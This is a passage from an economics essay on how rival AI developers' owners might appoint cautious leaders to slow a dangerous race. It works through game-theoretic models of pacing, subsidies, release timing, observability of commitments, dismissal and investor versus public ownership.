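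These numbers are very uncertain. The model leaves out the revenue a slower developer could earn by using its freed computing power to serve customers, so restraint might harm a firm less than it does in the model. Developers in the model also cannot change their research shares midway, so a rival cannot start slowly and speed up later, or wait to see whether a cautious leader lasts.

### When restraint lasts only if the other firm returns it

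In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change speed at any time, from a pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a constant rate *g*, which is slower than a firm at full speed. Neither firm is in danger while the more advanced one stays within what current safety knowledge can handle. Once that firm goes beyond this point, both face a risk of disaster, which may grow the further it goes. Pacing means advancing exactly as fast as safety knowledge does.

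A firm's profit grows at a rate *α* as its own capability advances and shrinks at a smaller rate *β* as its rival's does. Moving from pacing to full speed therefore raises the growth of its profit by (1 − *g*) × *α* if the rival does not change speed, but only by (1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*) if the rival speeds up too. These two amounts are the thresholds that decide how the firms behave:

| Hazard from racing | What the firms can sustain |
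|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*) | Racing only |
| Between the two thresholds | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*) × *α* | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

If the hazard is low, even two firms that trusted each other completely would rather race. If it is very high, a firm that is ahead gains by slowing down even if its rival never does. At hazard levels in between, both firms would prefer that they both slow down, but each will race if it expects the other to.

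In one example, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. One firm is slightly ahead and slows to let its rival catch up. If the rival then paces too, both stay safe permanently. If the rival keeps racing, slowing until it catches up gives the firm a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 from racing all along. That loss of about 1.5 percent is enough to make a profit-maximiser race, but a leader who gave even modest weight to the harm a disaster would do to others might accept it.

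The effect of a cautious leader also depends on which firm they run. In this model, the hazard depends only on the more advanced firm, so a firm that is behind does not make anyone safer by slowing down. It may even increase the danger, because the firm ahead is less willing to wait for a competitor that takes longer to catch up. In the simple contest, by contrast, the weaker firm gained from restraint. In Gan's model, every developer's research adds to the hazard, so caution helps wherever it occurs. Whether a cautious leader at the second-best developer does any good therefore depends on whether a slightly less advanced system can also cause a catastrophe.

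Between the thresholds, firms can sustain pacing by each threatening to race forever if the other stops pacing. A leader who would go slowly whatever the rival did could not make that threat, so the rival would have little reason to hold back. Judging by the model, an owner should look for a leader who prefers pacing but would race if the rival did. Such a leader may be hard to find, because someone who fears a catastrophe enough to slow down first may also be unwilling to race later.

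Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. Suppose safety knowledge advances at half full speed, and rivals learn about a new system only when a firm deploys it, a year after building it. A firm could then secretly gain a lead worth six months of full-speed work before its rival noticed. The lead would be permanent, even if the rival then raced in response. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the hazard is in the middle range, and stays there however far capabilities run ahead, pacing lasts only when the delay before rivals find out is below a certain length. When the hazard from racing is above the upper threshold, pacing can last whatever the delay, since neither firm wants to race even in secret.

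A firm can therefore gain by revealing its internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator track it. An owner who appoints a cautious leader but keeps the firm's research secret gives up part of the benefit, because competitors can see who runs the firm but not whether it has slowed down.

### When help for the more cautious developer backfires

An owner who wants a cautious leader but also wants the firm to keep up may give the leader more money for computing power. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies the closely related decision of which developer a government or supplier should subsidise. In its model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. In the main version, each developer can cause a disaster independently, so the chance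 of a safe outcome is the product of the developers' chances of avoiding one.

Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more concerned about safety than its rival often makes a disaster more likely. In their model, the subsidised developer becomes a stronger competitor, and its less careful rival cuts safety to keep up. In an invented example, the careful developer has a 90 percent chance of avoiding a disaster and its rival has an 80 percent chance, so the chance that both avoid one is 72 percent. If a subsidy raises the first figure to 95 percent but the rival's response lowers the second to 70 percent, the overall chance falls to 66.5 percent.

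Subsidising the less careful developer can produce a safer outcome than subsidising the more careful one. The advantage reduces the less careful developer's need to cut corners, and the more careful developer gives up less safety than its rival would when facing stronger competition. In one set of simulations, one developer expected to lose twice as much from a disaster as the other, and the subsidy halved the recipient's price for computing power. Helping the less worried developer produced a safer outcome at every level of conflict between safety and performance. With other assumptions about how productive safety and performance research are, helping the more worried developer was better when the conflict was strong.

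The result also depends on what makes a developer cautious. It may expect to lose more in a disaster, or it may think safety is harder to achieve. Suppose developers disagree about how hard safety is, and only the winner can cause a disaster. If their beliefs are far enough apart, it is always better to subsidise the one that thinks safety is harder. This does not hold when every developer can cause a disaster.

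A large enough subsidy avoids the problem. If one developer has such cheap computing power that no rival can compete, it can win and still spend heavily on safety, and the chance of disaster approaches zero. This assumes that the prize has a fixed value, so a developer that is far ahead gains nothing by going faster.

Jensen and colleagues' results are a warning to owners that modestly increasing a cautious leader's budget could undo some of the good of the appointment by frightening rivals. They are not evidence that appointing a cautious leader is dangerous, because the researchers did not test what happens when a developer becomes more cautious but its budget stays the same. The researchers also note that a developer that cared only about safety would not behave this way. They solved the model for many combinations of assumptions rather than proving a general result, so there may be exceptions.

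### Waiting to learn from a rival's release

A cautious leader may mainly affect when a product comes out. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can release an AI system now or later. The system may be unsafe, and a firm pays for only part of the harm it causes. An early release reveals whether the system is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it is not. A firm that waits can test the system privately, but the tests may be wrong. If only one firm releases early, it keeps a larger share of the market.

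Competition can lead firms to release too early or too late, compared with what would maximise their joint profit. They release too early to avoid losing customers to the first mover. This is more likely when their technologies are similar, because if one system is safe the other probably is too, and being second is then more costly. They release too late when each hopes to learn from the other's experience. As the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, firms typically go from releasing too early to waiting too long. When that chance is high enough, neither firm would release early, whether they competed or cooperated.

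A rival's response to a cautious leader depends on whether firms learn more from private tests or from watching each other's releases. If private tests are more informative, a firm has more reason to release early when its rival does. Both firms may then release early only because each expects the other to, which Choi and colleagues call a race driven by fear of missing out. In an invented example, each firm earns 5 if both wait and 2 if both release early. If only one releases early, it earns 4 and the other earns 1. A firm that expects its rival to release early will do the same, because it would earn only 1 by waiting. If the rival has appointed a leader who is certain to wait, the firm will wait too, because it earns 5 by waiting and 4 by releasing early. If both firms would otherwise release early, an investor who owns one of them would raise its earnings from 2 to 5 by appointing such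 a leader.

This is the most favourable case for a cautious leader in any of these models, since the leader gives up nothing once the rival has adjusted. It requires that both firms prefer waiting together and that fear of the other firm is the only reason they do not. If the first-mover advantage is large enough, the rival will release early even when it knows the cautious firm will wait, and the appointment lets the rival take the market.

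When firms learn more from a release than from private testing, each would rather its rival released first. If one firm's leader is certain to wait, the rival can't learn by watching that firm go first. The rival may keep waiting, or it may release its own system because no one else will. Waiting is not always best for the firms in this case, since an early release can provide information that both need. But where the possible harm to society is large, Choi and colleagues find that society is usually best off if neither firm releases early, as long as later profits and losses do not count too much more than earlier ones.

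### What the models imply for the choice of leader

The models differ most on how closely rivals match one firm's restraint. In Gan's main example, they match very little of it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, they can match all of it, but only if the hazard is high enough and, when the hazard is in the middle range, only if each firm would stop pacing if the other did. An investor owner would need to know which situation it was in before relying on a cautious leader to make money.

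The treaty models include someone who chooses a delegate, so their implication follows directly from the models. The contest entry comes from the worked example above. The implications of the AI models are inferred from results about how firms behave, because most of these models do not separate the owner from the leader.

| Model | What rivals do when one firm slows | Main assumption behind this | Implication for the choice of leader |
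|---|---|---|---|
| Contest for a prize | The stronger firm slows if the weaker one does | There is no shared hazard | From the example: a restrained leader helps the weaker firm's owner |
| Environmental treaty | The other side pays more if a negotiator cares less | Both sides must agree | Direct result: voters may prefer someone less concerned than they are |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | They slow down too | A catastrophe hurts every firm, and the commitment is credible | Inference: even an investor owner may gain from a cautious leader |
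| Gan | They slow part of the way, or speed up after mild restraint if the prize is small | Firms compete for a prize, and each adds to the hazard | Inference: a cautious leader lowers total risk, but mostly through the firm's own slowdown |
| Fudenberg and Koh | They pace or race, depending on the hazard and what they expect | Only the more advanced firm creates the hazard | Inference: appoint a cautious leader at the firm that is ahead, and one who would race if the rival did |
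| Jensen and colleagues | Not tested; a rival may cut safety when a cautious firm gets cheaper computing power | Every firm can cause a disaster | Inference: be wary of pairing a cautious leader with a modestly larger budget |
| Choi and colleagues | They may wait too, or release alone | What firms learn from private tests and from each other's releases | Inference: a leader who is sure to wait helps most when firms release early only out of fear of each other |

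## Why the commitment must be visible and hard to undo

Models of strategic delegation assume that rivals know a leader's objectives and that the owner will not secretly change them. Neither assumption is certain to hold in practice. The owner of an AI developer could announce a chief executive who will put safety first, then privately promise that person a large bonus for beating a competitor to the next model. Rivals who suspect this have little reason to respond to the announcement.

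### When rivals cannot see the leader's goals

In the earlier quantity example, a bonus of 3 per unit raised the first owner's profit from 16 to 18 because the rival cut its output from 4 units to 3. If the rival can't see the bonus and expects none, it still makes 4 units. A manager with the bonus then makes 5.5 units, the price falls to 2.50 and the owner earns only 13.75.

Now suppose the rival believes the bonus is real and makes 3 units. The owner can do better by secretly cancelling it, since a profit-maximising manager would make 4.5 units and earn the firm 20.25 instead of 18. The rival can work this out, so it won't believe the bonus is real. Both firms end up making 4 units, as they would if neither owner could delegate.

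Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argues more generally that when rivals cannot see contracts, delegation does not change the Nash equilibrium outcomes, in which everyone is making a best response to everyone else. For his result to hold, it must be common knowledge that some contract solves the usual problems of motivating a manager and that the owner and manager value income and effort in the same way.

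Katz expects these conditions to fail in most real cases. Terms an owner adopts for ordinary reasons may then commit the firm as a side effect. For example, if everyone knows that no capable manager will take a job without protection against losses, rivals can expect the manager to take more risks even without seeing the contract. By the same reasoning, if a developer can recruit good researchers only by giving its chief executive real authority over safety, rivals can infer that the authority is real.

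*Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) also describes situations where hidden delegation helps. The benefit depends on whether the owner gives the delegate incentives or instructions, whether the players meet repeatedly, and how likely rivals are to observe the arrangement.

Rivals may also learn something just from seeing that an owner has hired a delegate. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) shows this with a bargaining game. A proposer splits $6 by offering the responder either $1 or $5 and keeping the rest. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who plays in person accepts either offer, so the proposer offers $1.

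Suppose the responder can hire a delegate under one of two contracts. A weak delegate earns a fee for accepting any offer, and a tough one earns it only for accepting the high offer or refusing the low one. The proposer can see that the responder has hired a delegate, but not under which contract. The responder would gain nothing by hiring a weak delegate, because the responder would have accepted any offer anyway. The proposer should therefore conclude that the delegate is tough and offer $5. The responder gains as long as the delegate costs less than $4 in total.

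A proposer who thinks the responder hired the delegate by mistake might still make the low offer. Koçkesen and Ok consider this implausible because hiring someone takes time and effort. Their argument requires that only one side can delegate, that the two sides move in turn, and that the responder and delegate cannot change their contract once play begins. The better outcome must also be a Nash equilibrium of the game without delegates, so their result does not show that a secret bonus would work in the quantity example, which has only one equilibrium.

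The inference is weaker for an AI developer, because every company needs a chief executive and the appointment alone reveals little. Rivals may learn more if the owner passes over someone who would clearly have made more money. But the owner may have wanted only to reassure staff or regulators, without intending to let the leader slow anything down.

### When rivals see the commitment imperfectly

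*Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) examines what happens if rivals can see a commitment but occasionally misread it. *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) gives the payoffs in Bagwell's example. The table adapts them to two developers by adding 3 to the rival's payoff whenever the first developer slows, so that the first developer's restraint benefits the rival without changing the rival's best responses. Each cell lists the first developer's payoff first.

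| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| First developer slows | 5, 5 | 3, 4 |
| First developer races | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The first developer earns 1 more by racing than by going slowly, whatever the rival does, and the rival does best by matching the first developer's pace. If the first developer's owner can visibly appoint a leader who is certain to go slowly, the rival slows too, and the owner earns 5 instead of the 4 it earns when both race.

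Suppose instead that the rival receives a report about the leader that is correct 99 percent of the time. If the rival is certain that the leader is cautious, it will treat any report that the leader will race as an error and slow anyway. The owner can then appoint a leader who races and earn 6. The rival should foresee this, so it cannot be certain that the leader is cautious. If the rival is certain that the leader will race, it will ignore reports of caution and race too. When neither side randomises, the only equilibrium is for both to race, however small the chance of error.

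Van Damme and Hurkens reply in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding equilibria in which players randomise. In the example, the owner could appoint a cautious leader 99 percent of the time. A report that the leader will race is then as likely to be true as false, so the rival takes it seriously and races about half the time when it receives one. This makes the owner willing to appoint a cautious leader, and the owner earns about 4.99. Such an equilibrium exists when the reports are correct at least three quarters of the time. At exactly three quarters, the owner earns 4.5, which gives it half the gain it would make if rivals could see the leader perfectly.

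*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extends the reply to larger groups. Except for unusual combinations of payoffs, at least one outcome of the game with perfect observation approximately survives a small amount of noise in what players observe.

Experimental results also favour this reply. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) had students play a similar game for five rounds, with a new opponent each time. When the reports were wrong 1 percent of the time, 19 of 20 first movers committed in the last round. When they were wrong 10 percent of the time, fewer committed at first, but 14 of 20 did by the end. However, after every round the students learned what their opponents had really done, and AI developers may not.

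A small error in the reports therefore seems a weaker objection than complete secrecy, but the cost of checking could matter more. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, even a small cost of observing the first mover removes the value of commitment if the players are fully rational. A rival that is sure what it will find has no reason to pay to look, and a firm that nobody is watching has no reason to keep its promise. Commitment can regain its value if the players are less than fully rational. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) finds that the value can also survive in a contest where the rival chooses how precise a signal to buy. An owner who wants rivals to respond should still make evidence of the leader's restraint free and easy to check.

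### When the owner and leader can change the deal

Rivals who can see the original contract may still expect the owner and leader to change it. Suppose the proposer in the bargaining game offers $1 to the responder's tough delegate. If the delegate refuses, the responder gets nothing, so the responder could pay the delegate an extra 50 cents to accept and keep the other 50 cents. Both would gain, so a proposer who expects this deal will make the low offer.

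*Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009) explains why this problem is general. The contract influences the proposer only because it would make the delegate act in a way that leaves the delegate and responder jointly worse off. If the proposer tests the threat, the delegate and responder both want a new contract. The problem is worse with a cautious leader. A tough delegate's threat involves no loss while the proposer believes it, but in the race example the owner forgoes a payoff of 1 for as long as the leader is cautious.

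In *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, Dewatripont (1988) studies a firm that signs a contract with its workers to keep production high and so discourage a competitor from entering the market. If the firm and workers have the same information, the contract is useless, because they would agree to cut production once the competitor had entered. But if one side has private information, the commitment can survive, because the two sides may be unable to agree on a reduction that gives the informed side no reason to misrepresent its situation.

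Gerratana and Koçkesen find that a similar obstacle arises when one party to a contract cannot see what the rival has done. For example, an AI developer's leader might ask the board to relax a safety rule because a competitor has started racing. If the board can't check the claim, it may suspect an excuse and refuse. Secrecy about capabilities makes restraint harder to verify, but it could also make a safety rule harder to renegotiate. This does not work in every game, and in one of Gerratana and Koçkesen's two examples the contract still has no effect.

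An owner might also announce one contract and secretly replace it before the managers compete. *Competing Vertical Structures* (Caillaud, Jullien and Picard, 1995) studies this case with managers who have private information about themselves. Whether the announcement still influences the rival depends on whether the managers' actions are strategic complements and on how the rival's action directly affects the owner. The rule for choosing a manager depends on the same two factors.

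### Contract, character, charter and outside control

Owners can commit through something other than a contract. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* (Fulghieri and Nagarajan, 1992) contrasts contracts with capital investment. The parties to a contract can cancel it whenever they both want to, but a firm that has built a factory can't easily recover the money. A leader's character, a company charter and outside control fall between the two in how hard they are to undo. The comparison below assumes that each works as intended.

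| What carries the commitment | What rivals can see | What it takes to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Pay contract | The published terms, but not side promises | Agreement between the owner and leader, possibly in secret |
| Leader's known character | Career, past statements and earlier sacrifices | Dismissal, which rivals usually notice |
| Company charter | The written rules, but not how directors will apply them | A formal change by whoever has the right to amend them |
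| Control by a body with no financial stake | Its members and legal powers, but not private pressure on them | Replacing the members, removing their powers or persuading them to give way |

A delegate's character is harder to change than their pay. A delegate who is paid to refuse low offers will accept one for a larger fee, but a delegate who finds low offers insulting may still refuse. The owner would then have to appoint someone else, and rivals could see the change.

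*Indirect Evolution Versus Strategic Delegation* (Dufwenberg and Güth, 1997) compares delegation with the evolution of preferences. Research on that evolution suggests why people with unusual aims don't disappear in competition. In almost every game, some departure from maximising one's own payoff benefits the person who has it. The gain comes from how others respond, as it does when an owner chooses a manager. Selection for higher payoffs therefore doesn't eliminate such preferences, and they can survive even when others see them imperfectly. But the favoured preference may not be caution. In the quantity example, it would be a desire to produce too much. The owner may also still be able to replace a cautious leader.

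A charter can bind whoever leads the company. Glaeser and Shleifer's *Not-For-Profit Entrepreneurs* explains why even a selfish founder might choose nonprofit status. The founder of a nonprofit cannot take profits as cash, only as perks such as better offices or shorter hours. These are usually worth less to them than cash, so they have less reason to exploit customers, staff or donors. Suppose a founder could save 10 by secretly lowering quality but would feel 6 worth of discomfort about it. They will do it if they can keep the 10 as cash, but not if they have to spend it on perks worth only 4 to them. Customers who understand this may pay more or buy from the nonprofit instead of a competitor.

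Nonprofit status also weakens the founder's reasons to keep expenses down. A commentary by the Society for Institutional and Organizational Economics concludes that nonprofit status makes sense when this drawback is smaller than the benefit of removing the temptation to lower quality.

A promise that reassures customers only partly reassures rivals in a race. People who can't keep the profits from winning have less financial reason to hurry, but they may still want to be first for the prestige, or because they trust themselves with the technology more than they trust their rivals. A nonprofit with a safety mission could race for that last reason without breaking its charter. Rivals would therefore need to know what the people who control it believe, as well as how they are paid.

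### An owner who can dismiss the leader

A pay contract can change only if the owner and leader both agree. An owner with the right to dismiss at will can replace the leader without the leader's agreement, so appointing a cautious leader may be a weaker commitment than the leader's pay contract. In the race example, the owner earns 5 while both developers go slowly. If the owner then replaces the leader and the rival has no time to react, the owner earns 6. A rival that expects this will race from the start, and both will earn 4.

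The appointment can still work if the owner would lose more by dismissing the leader than the 1 it would gain from racing, for example because researchers would resign or a legal dispute would delay the next model. But the gain from racing could rise to 20 as the developers approach a very large prize, and then the same resignations would no longer deter the owner. The owner therefore has the strongest reason to dismiss a cautious leader when there is most to gain from racing, which may also be when restraint matters most for safety.

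A charter can make dismissal slow or expensive, whereas a body with no financial stake has no direct reason to replace the leader because it does not receive the extra 1 from doing so. It may still give in to investors who insist on a faster pace if the company would run out of money without them.

When an owner publicly dismisses a leader, rivals are warned. If they can speed up immediately, the owner gains only a short head start, which may not be worth the disruption. A private threat of dismissal is harder to detect, because a leader who speeds up to keep the job remains in office. Rivals who watch only for a change of chief executive will miss this, so they need evidence of how the developer is using its computing power and testing its models.

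An owner does not always have a reason to dismiss a cautious leader. In the earlier example of two firms that release early only because each fears the other will, the owner earns 5 if both wait and 4 if it releases alone. Once the rival has decided to wait, the owner would gain nothing financially by replacing the leader. An investor owner with full power to dismiss can therefore make a credible appointment when caution is still in the firm's interest after the rival responds. In the race example, caution is not in the firm's interest at that point, so the commitment needs protection from the owner.

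### Feigned aims and drift

If a reputation for caution helps candidates get the post, ambitious candidates have a reason to seek one. Someone who wants to win the race can easily claim to fear a catastrophe. For central bankers, Rogoff proposed looking at a candidate's career and past statements. For an AI developer, this evidence is most convincing if the candidate gave up money or influence for safety before doing so could help them become chief executive.

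An owner can also pretend to hand over control. *Lying about Delegation* reports a 2015 experiment in which a person dividing money could let a third party decide or only claim to have done so. Participants often made the decision themselves and claimed that the third party had made it. An AI developer's owner could similarly mislead rivals by naming a respected safety advocate chief executive while someone else sets the pace of development.

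Even a sincere leader's views may change. Years of competition, a large shareholding or constant contact with investors could make the next release seem more urgent and its dangers less serious. The leader may also come to believe that the developer has to win because its rivals are worse. This can happen without any lying, and the leader's old statements may continue to reassure rivals after the leader has stopped believing them.

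In the race example, the rival will slow only if it thinks the leader is at least 50 percent likely to be cautious. Suppose the rival is initially 70 percent confident of this, and thinks there is a 10 percent chance each year that a cautious leader quietly stops being cautious. Without new evidence, its confidence falls to 51 percent after three years and 46 percent after four, so it starts racing. The leader's biography becomes less informative with time, but regular independent checks on the developer's conduct could prevent this loss of confidence.

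A fixed term or a charter that prevents investors from removing a cautious leader can also prevent them from removing one who only pretended to be cautious or has since changed. An owner could instead allow dismissal only for breaking stated safety commitments, and let a body with no financial stake decide whether the leader has broken them. Rivals would then need to trust that body to be independent and competent, and it would need enough access to the developer's work to notice that the leader had changed.

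## What investors would choose and what the public would choose

An investor wants a cautious leader only to the extent that caution raises the return on their own stake, whereas a public owner may want one even if the appointment earns it nothing.

### Two labs and one hazard

In a hypothetical example, two labs each choose a speed. Each lab's investors receive 16 times their lab's share of the total speed, which is what they expect to win, minus the total speed, which is their part of the shared hazard.

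A leader may weigh the hazard more or less heavily than the investors do. Let *h* be the weight that lab 1's leader gives it and *k* the weight that lab 2's leader gives it. A profit-maximising leader has a weight of 1. Lab 1's leader tries to maximise:

16 × (lab 1's speed / total speed) − *h* × total speed

If lab 1 goes slightly faster, each extra unit of speed adds 16 × lab 2's speed / (total speed)² to the first term and *h* to the second. The leader stops where these are equal. Lab 2's leader does the same with *k* and lab 1's speed. Adding the two conditions together gives the total speed, and dividing one by the other gives each lab's share:

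total speed = 16 / (*h* + *k*)

lab 1's share of it = *k* / (*h* + *k*)

| Leaders | Weights *h* and *k* | Speeds | Payoffs to the labs' investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both maximise profit | 1 and 1 | 4 and 4 | 0 and 0 |
| Lab 1's leader is cautious | 3 and 1 | 1 and 3 | 0 and 8 |
| Lab 1's leader is hasty | 1/3 and 1 | 9 and 3 | 0 and −8 |
| Lab 1's leader is cautious, lab 2's ignores the hazard | 3 and almost 0 | almost 0 and 5.33 | −5.33 and 10.67 |

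Each lab's investors get 16 times the lab's share of the total speed, minus the total speed. With two profit-maximisers, the total speed is 16/2 = 8 and each lab has half of it, so each lab's investors get 8 − 8 = 0. With the cautious leader, the total is 16/4 = 4 and lab 1 has a quarter of it, so its investors get 4 − 4 = 0 and lab 2's get 12 − 4 = 8. With the hasty leader, the total is 12 and lab 1 has three quarters of it, so its investors get 12 − 12 = 0 and lab 2's get 4 − 12 = −8.

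Lab 1's investors are therefore indifferent between the three leaders as long as lab 2's leader maximises profit. Anyone who also counts harm outside the lab would have a preference. Suppose each unit of total speed causes harm of 5 to people who own neither lab. A public owner of lab 1 that subtracts this harm from its own return gets −40 with a profit-maximiser, −20 with the cautious leader and −60 with the hasty one.

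Lab 2's investors can respond by appointing their own leader. If lab 1's leader has a weight of 3 and lab 2's leader has a weight of *k*, lab 2's investors get 32/(3 + *k*). This rises as *k* falls, so they do best with a leader who ignores the hazard. As *k* approaches 0, lab 2's speed approaches 5.33, the speed at which lab 1's cautious leader gives up. Lab 1's investors then win nothing and bear a hazard of 5.33, while lab 2's investors get 16 − 5.33 = 10.67.

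Investors in lab 1 who foresee this response will not appoint the cautious leader. A public owner still would, because its payoff after the response is −32, compared with −40 without the appointment. The appointment lowers total speed from 8 to 5.33, and the public owner gains whenever each unit of speed harms outsiders by more than 2.

Lab 1's investors are exactly indifferent between leaders only because, in this contest, they lose 1 per unit of total speed to the hazard. A profit-maximising leader at lab 2 always picks a speed at which lab 1's expected winnings equal the total speed, so the investors' winnings and losses cancel. If they lost 1.5 per unit, their net payoff would be minus half the total speed, and they would want a cautious leader. If they lost 0.5 per unit, it would be plus half the total speed, and they would want a hasty one.

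### Public firms in ordinary markets

Economists have mostly studied public owners in markets where a state-owned firm competes with private ones. *Incentive Schemes as Strategic Variables* (Barros, 1995) applied the two-stage game of owners and managers to such a market. The public usually benefits from more output in these markets because it lowers prices, so the public firm competes more aggressively than the private ones. In an AI race with a large shared hazard, the public may instead benefit from slower development.

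Matsumura (1998), in *Partial Privatization in Mixed Duopoly*, asked how much of a firm the state should own when the firm competes with a private one. He assumed that the firm maximises a mixture of profit and social welfare, and that welfare counts for more when the state holds more shares. He found that, under fairly general conditions, the state should own some but not all of the firm.

A hypothetical example shows why. Two firms sell the same product, the price is 12 minus their total output, and each firm's cost is half the square of its own output. Welfare is what customers gain plus both firms' profits.

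| Weight on profit at the partly public firm | Output of the partly public and private firms | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 and 3 | 45 |
| 20% | 4.29 and 2.57 | 46.29 |
| 0% | 4.80 and 2.40 | 46.08 |

When the public firm ignores profit, it expands until its last unit costs 4.80 to make, while the private firm's last unit costs only 2.40. If the public firm cuts back a little, the private firm replaces some of the output more cheaply, and society gains. A public owner that anticipates this response therefore wants a manager who cares slightly less about the public than the owner does.

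An AI developer under public ownership might face a similar problem. If its restraint drives customers and researchers to a rival whose systems are more dangerous, its owner should want a leader who keeps pace with the rival to some extent. If the rival is no more dangerous and speeds up by less than the developer slows down, the owner can choose a more cautious leader.

Matsumura's assumption that welfare counts for more as the state's holding grows does not hold when the state owns shares without votes. Such shares give the state dividends but no formal say over the leader.

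### Socially minded managers who raise profits

An investor can gain from a manager with social aims even in a market with no shared hazard. *Socially Responsible Firms and Endogenous Choice of Strategic Incentives* (Kopel and Brand, 2012) models a profit-maximising firm that competes with one that also values its customers' gains. Both owners choose to hire managers. If the firms' costs are similar, the socially concerned firm ends up with a larger market share and a higher profit. As it puts more weight on customers, its profit rises up to a point and then falls.

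However, this result gives little support for appointing cautious AI leaders. Concern for customers makes the firm produce more, as the sales bonus did in the earlier quantity example, whereas concern about a catastrophe would make a developer do less.

*Strategic Corporate Social Responsibility Activities and Corporate Governance in Imperfectly Competitive Markets* (Manasakis, Mitrokostas and Petrakis, 2014) gives a reason to appoint such a leader that does not depend on rivals. Customers may pay more for a responsibly made product but be unable to check how the firm made it. Owners can convince them by hiring a chief executive who personally cares about responsibility and leaving the decisions to that person. By the same reasoning, an AI developer's investors would want as much caution as customers will pay for, and customers may not pay to protect strangers.

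### The case for leaving the choice to investors

The best argument that investors might be enough is that they also own shares in other companies. A catastrophe, or even a severe economic disruption, would lower the value of a pension fund's shares in banks, retailers and carmakers as well as its shares in an AI developer, so a fund that owns a little of everything would pay for much of the damage itself.

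Suppose a developer is worth $3 trillion and all companies together are worth $100 trillion (both figures are invented). The developer's leader can raise its value by 10 percent, but only by adding some chance of a catastrophe that makes every company worthless. An investor who owns only the developer will accept up to 9 percentage points of extra risk, since a 91 percent chance of $3.3 trillion is worth about as much as a certain $3 trillion. An investor who owns the same fraction of every company would get that fraction of the $300 billion gain but could lose the same fraction of $100 trillion, and so will accept only 0.3 percentage points.

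Investors who hold stakes in several developers have a further reason to prefer a cautious leader. If the investors who control lab 1 in the constructed example also own some of lab 2, appointing the cautious leader leaves lab 1's payoff unchanged and raises lab 2's from 0 to 8, so even a small stake in lab 2 makes them prefer that leader. If lab 2 then appoints a leader who ignores the hazard, lab 1's payoff falls by 5.33, but the investors still gain overall if their percentage stake in lab 2 is more than half their percentage stake in lab 1.

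Lab 2's controlling investors may not want to respond that way either. If the percentage they own of lab 1 is more than half the percentage they own of lab 2, they too do better with a cautious leader. Widespread cross-ownership could therefore produce a slowdown even if there is no public owner and no investor cares about strangers.

This argument is serious, but even in theory it leaves out people who own no shares. The diversified investor above accepts a 0.3-percentage-point increase in the chance of catastrophe, about one in 330, in return for $300 billion. People without shares would bear the same risk and receive none of the money. In Gan's model of the race, three developers that maximised their joint payoff would still run a 6 percent chance of catastrophe. An owner of all three would accept that risk, but a public owner that also considered everyone else's interests would presumably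 go slower.

The argument also works only if diversified investors control the decision. A founder with most of the votes and most of their wealth in one developer will accept far more risk than a pension fund would. Fund managers may know little about the hazard or leave such questions to the board. An investor who wants competing labs to slow down may also want them to charge customers more.

### Shareholders with a conscience

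Some investors would give up money to avoid harming others. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argued in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017) that companies should serve their shareholders' ethical concerns as well as their financial interests. Part of their reasoning is that harm can be cheaper to prevent than to repair. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, gives their example that not burning coal is more efficient than cleaning the air afterwards. Similarly, it may be easier for a developer to hold back a dangerous AI system than for outsiders to contain it.

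Hart and Zingales also explained why companies with such shareholders may still abandon their social aims. In what they called amoral drift, control passes to buyers who value only profit, or boards give up the aims to keep those buyers away.

In an invented case, a company has a million shares, each with a different owner. A bidder offers each owner 1 more than their share is worth, and would then run the company in a way that does 3 million in harm. After subtracting the other shareholders' gains of about 1 million, the net loss to other people is about 2 million. Each shareholder gives other people's losses a tenth of the weight they give their own.

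A shareholder who sells gets the extra 1 for certain. If the chance that this one sale decides the outcome is one in a million, the harm counts for only 0.2 in the decision, so the shareholder sells. Everyone reasons the same way, and the bidder wins. If the shareholders vote on the bid instead, a vote matters only when it is decisive. In that case the shareholder compares a gain of 1 with harm that counts for 200,000, and so votes against the bid, despite being willing to sell before.

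Drift can happen without a bid. According to the *Harvard Law Review* chapter, Hart and Zingales expected boards to adopt profitable but harmful strategies to deter bidders, and because directors wrongly believe the law requires them to maximise shareholder value. Such a board could replace a cautious leader even if most of its shareholders would have voted to keep them.

*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares voting with selling shares or boycotting products. If most investors are even slightly socially responsible, voting leads companies to the best outcome for society. Selling does so only if everyone is significantly socially responsible, because otherwise less concerned investors buy the shares at a slightly lower price. If most investors are purely selfish, selling and boycotts work better than voting, but neither generally reaches the best outcome.

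This suggests that an investor who worries about an AI catastrophe may do more good by buying voting shares in a developer and supporting a cautious leader than by refusing to invest. But the investment could speed the developer up, particularly if the investor buys newly issued shares, and voting helps only if the shares carry enough power over the board.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that private AI developers face a different threat from the one Hart and Zingales described. These developers pay scarce researchers and suppliers of computing power partly in shares. Such "superstakeholders" want the shares to rise, and unlike ordinary shareholders they can cripple the company by leaving. A board that is protected from its shareholders can therefore still lose a dispute about the company's leader. The chapter suggests this may have happened when OpenAI's board dismissed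 Sam Altman in 2023.

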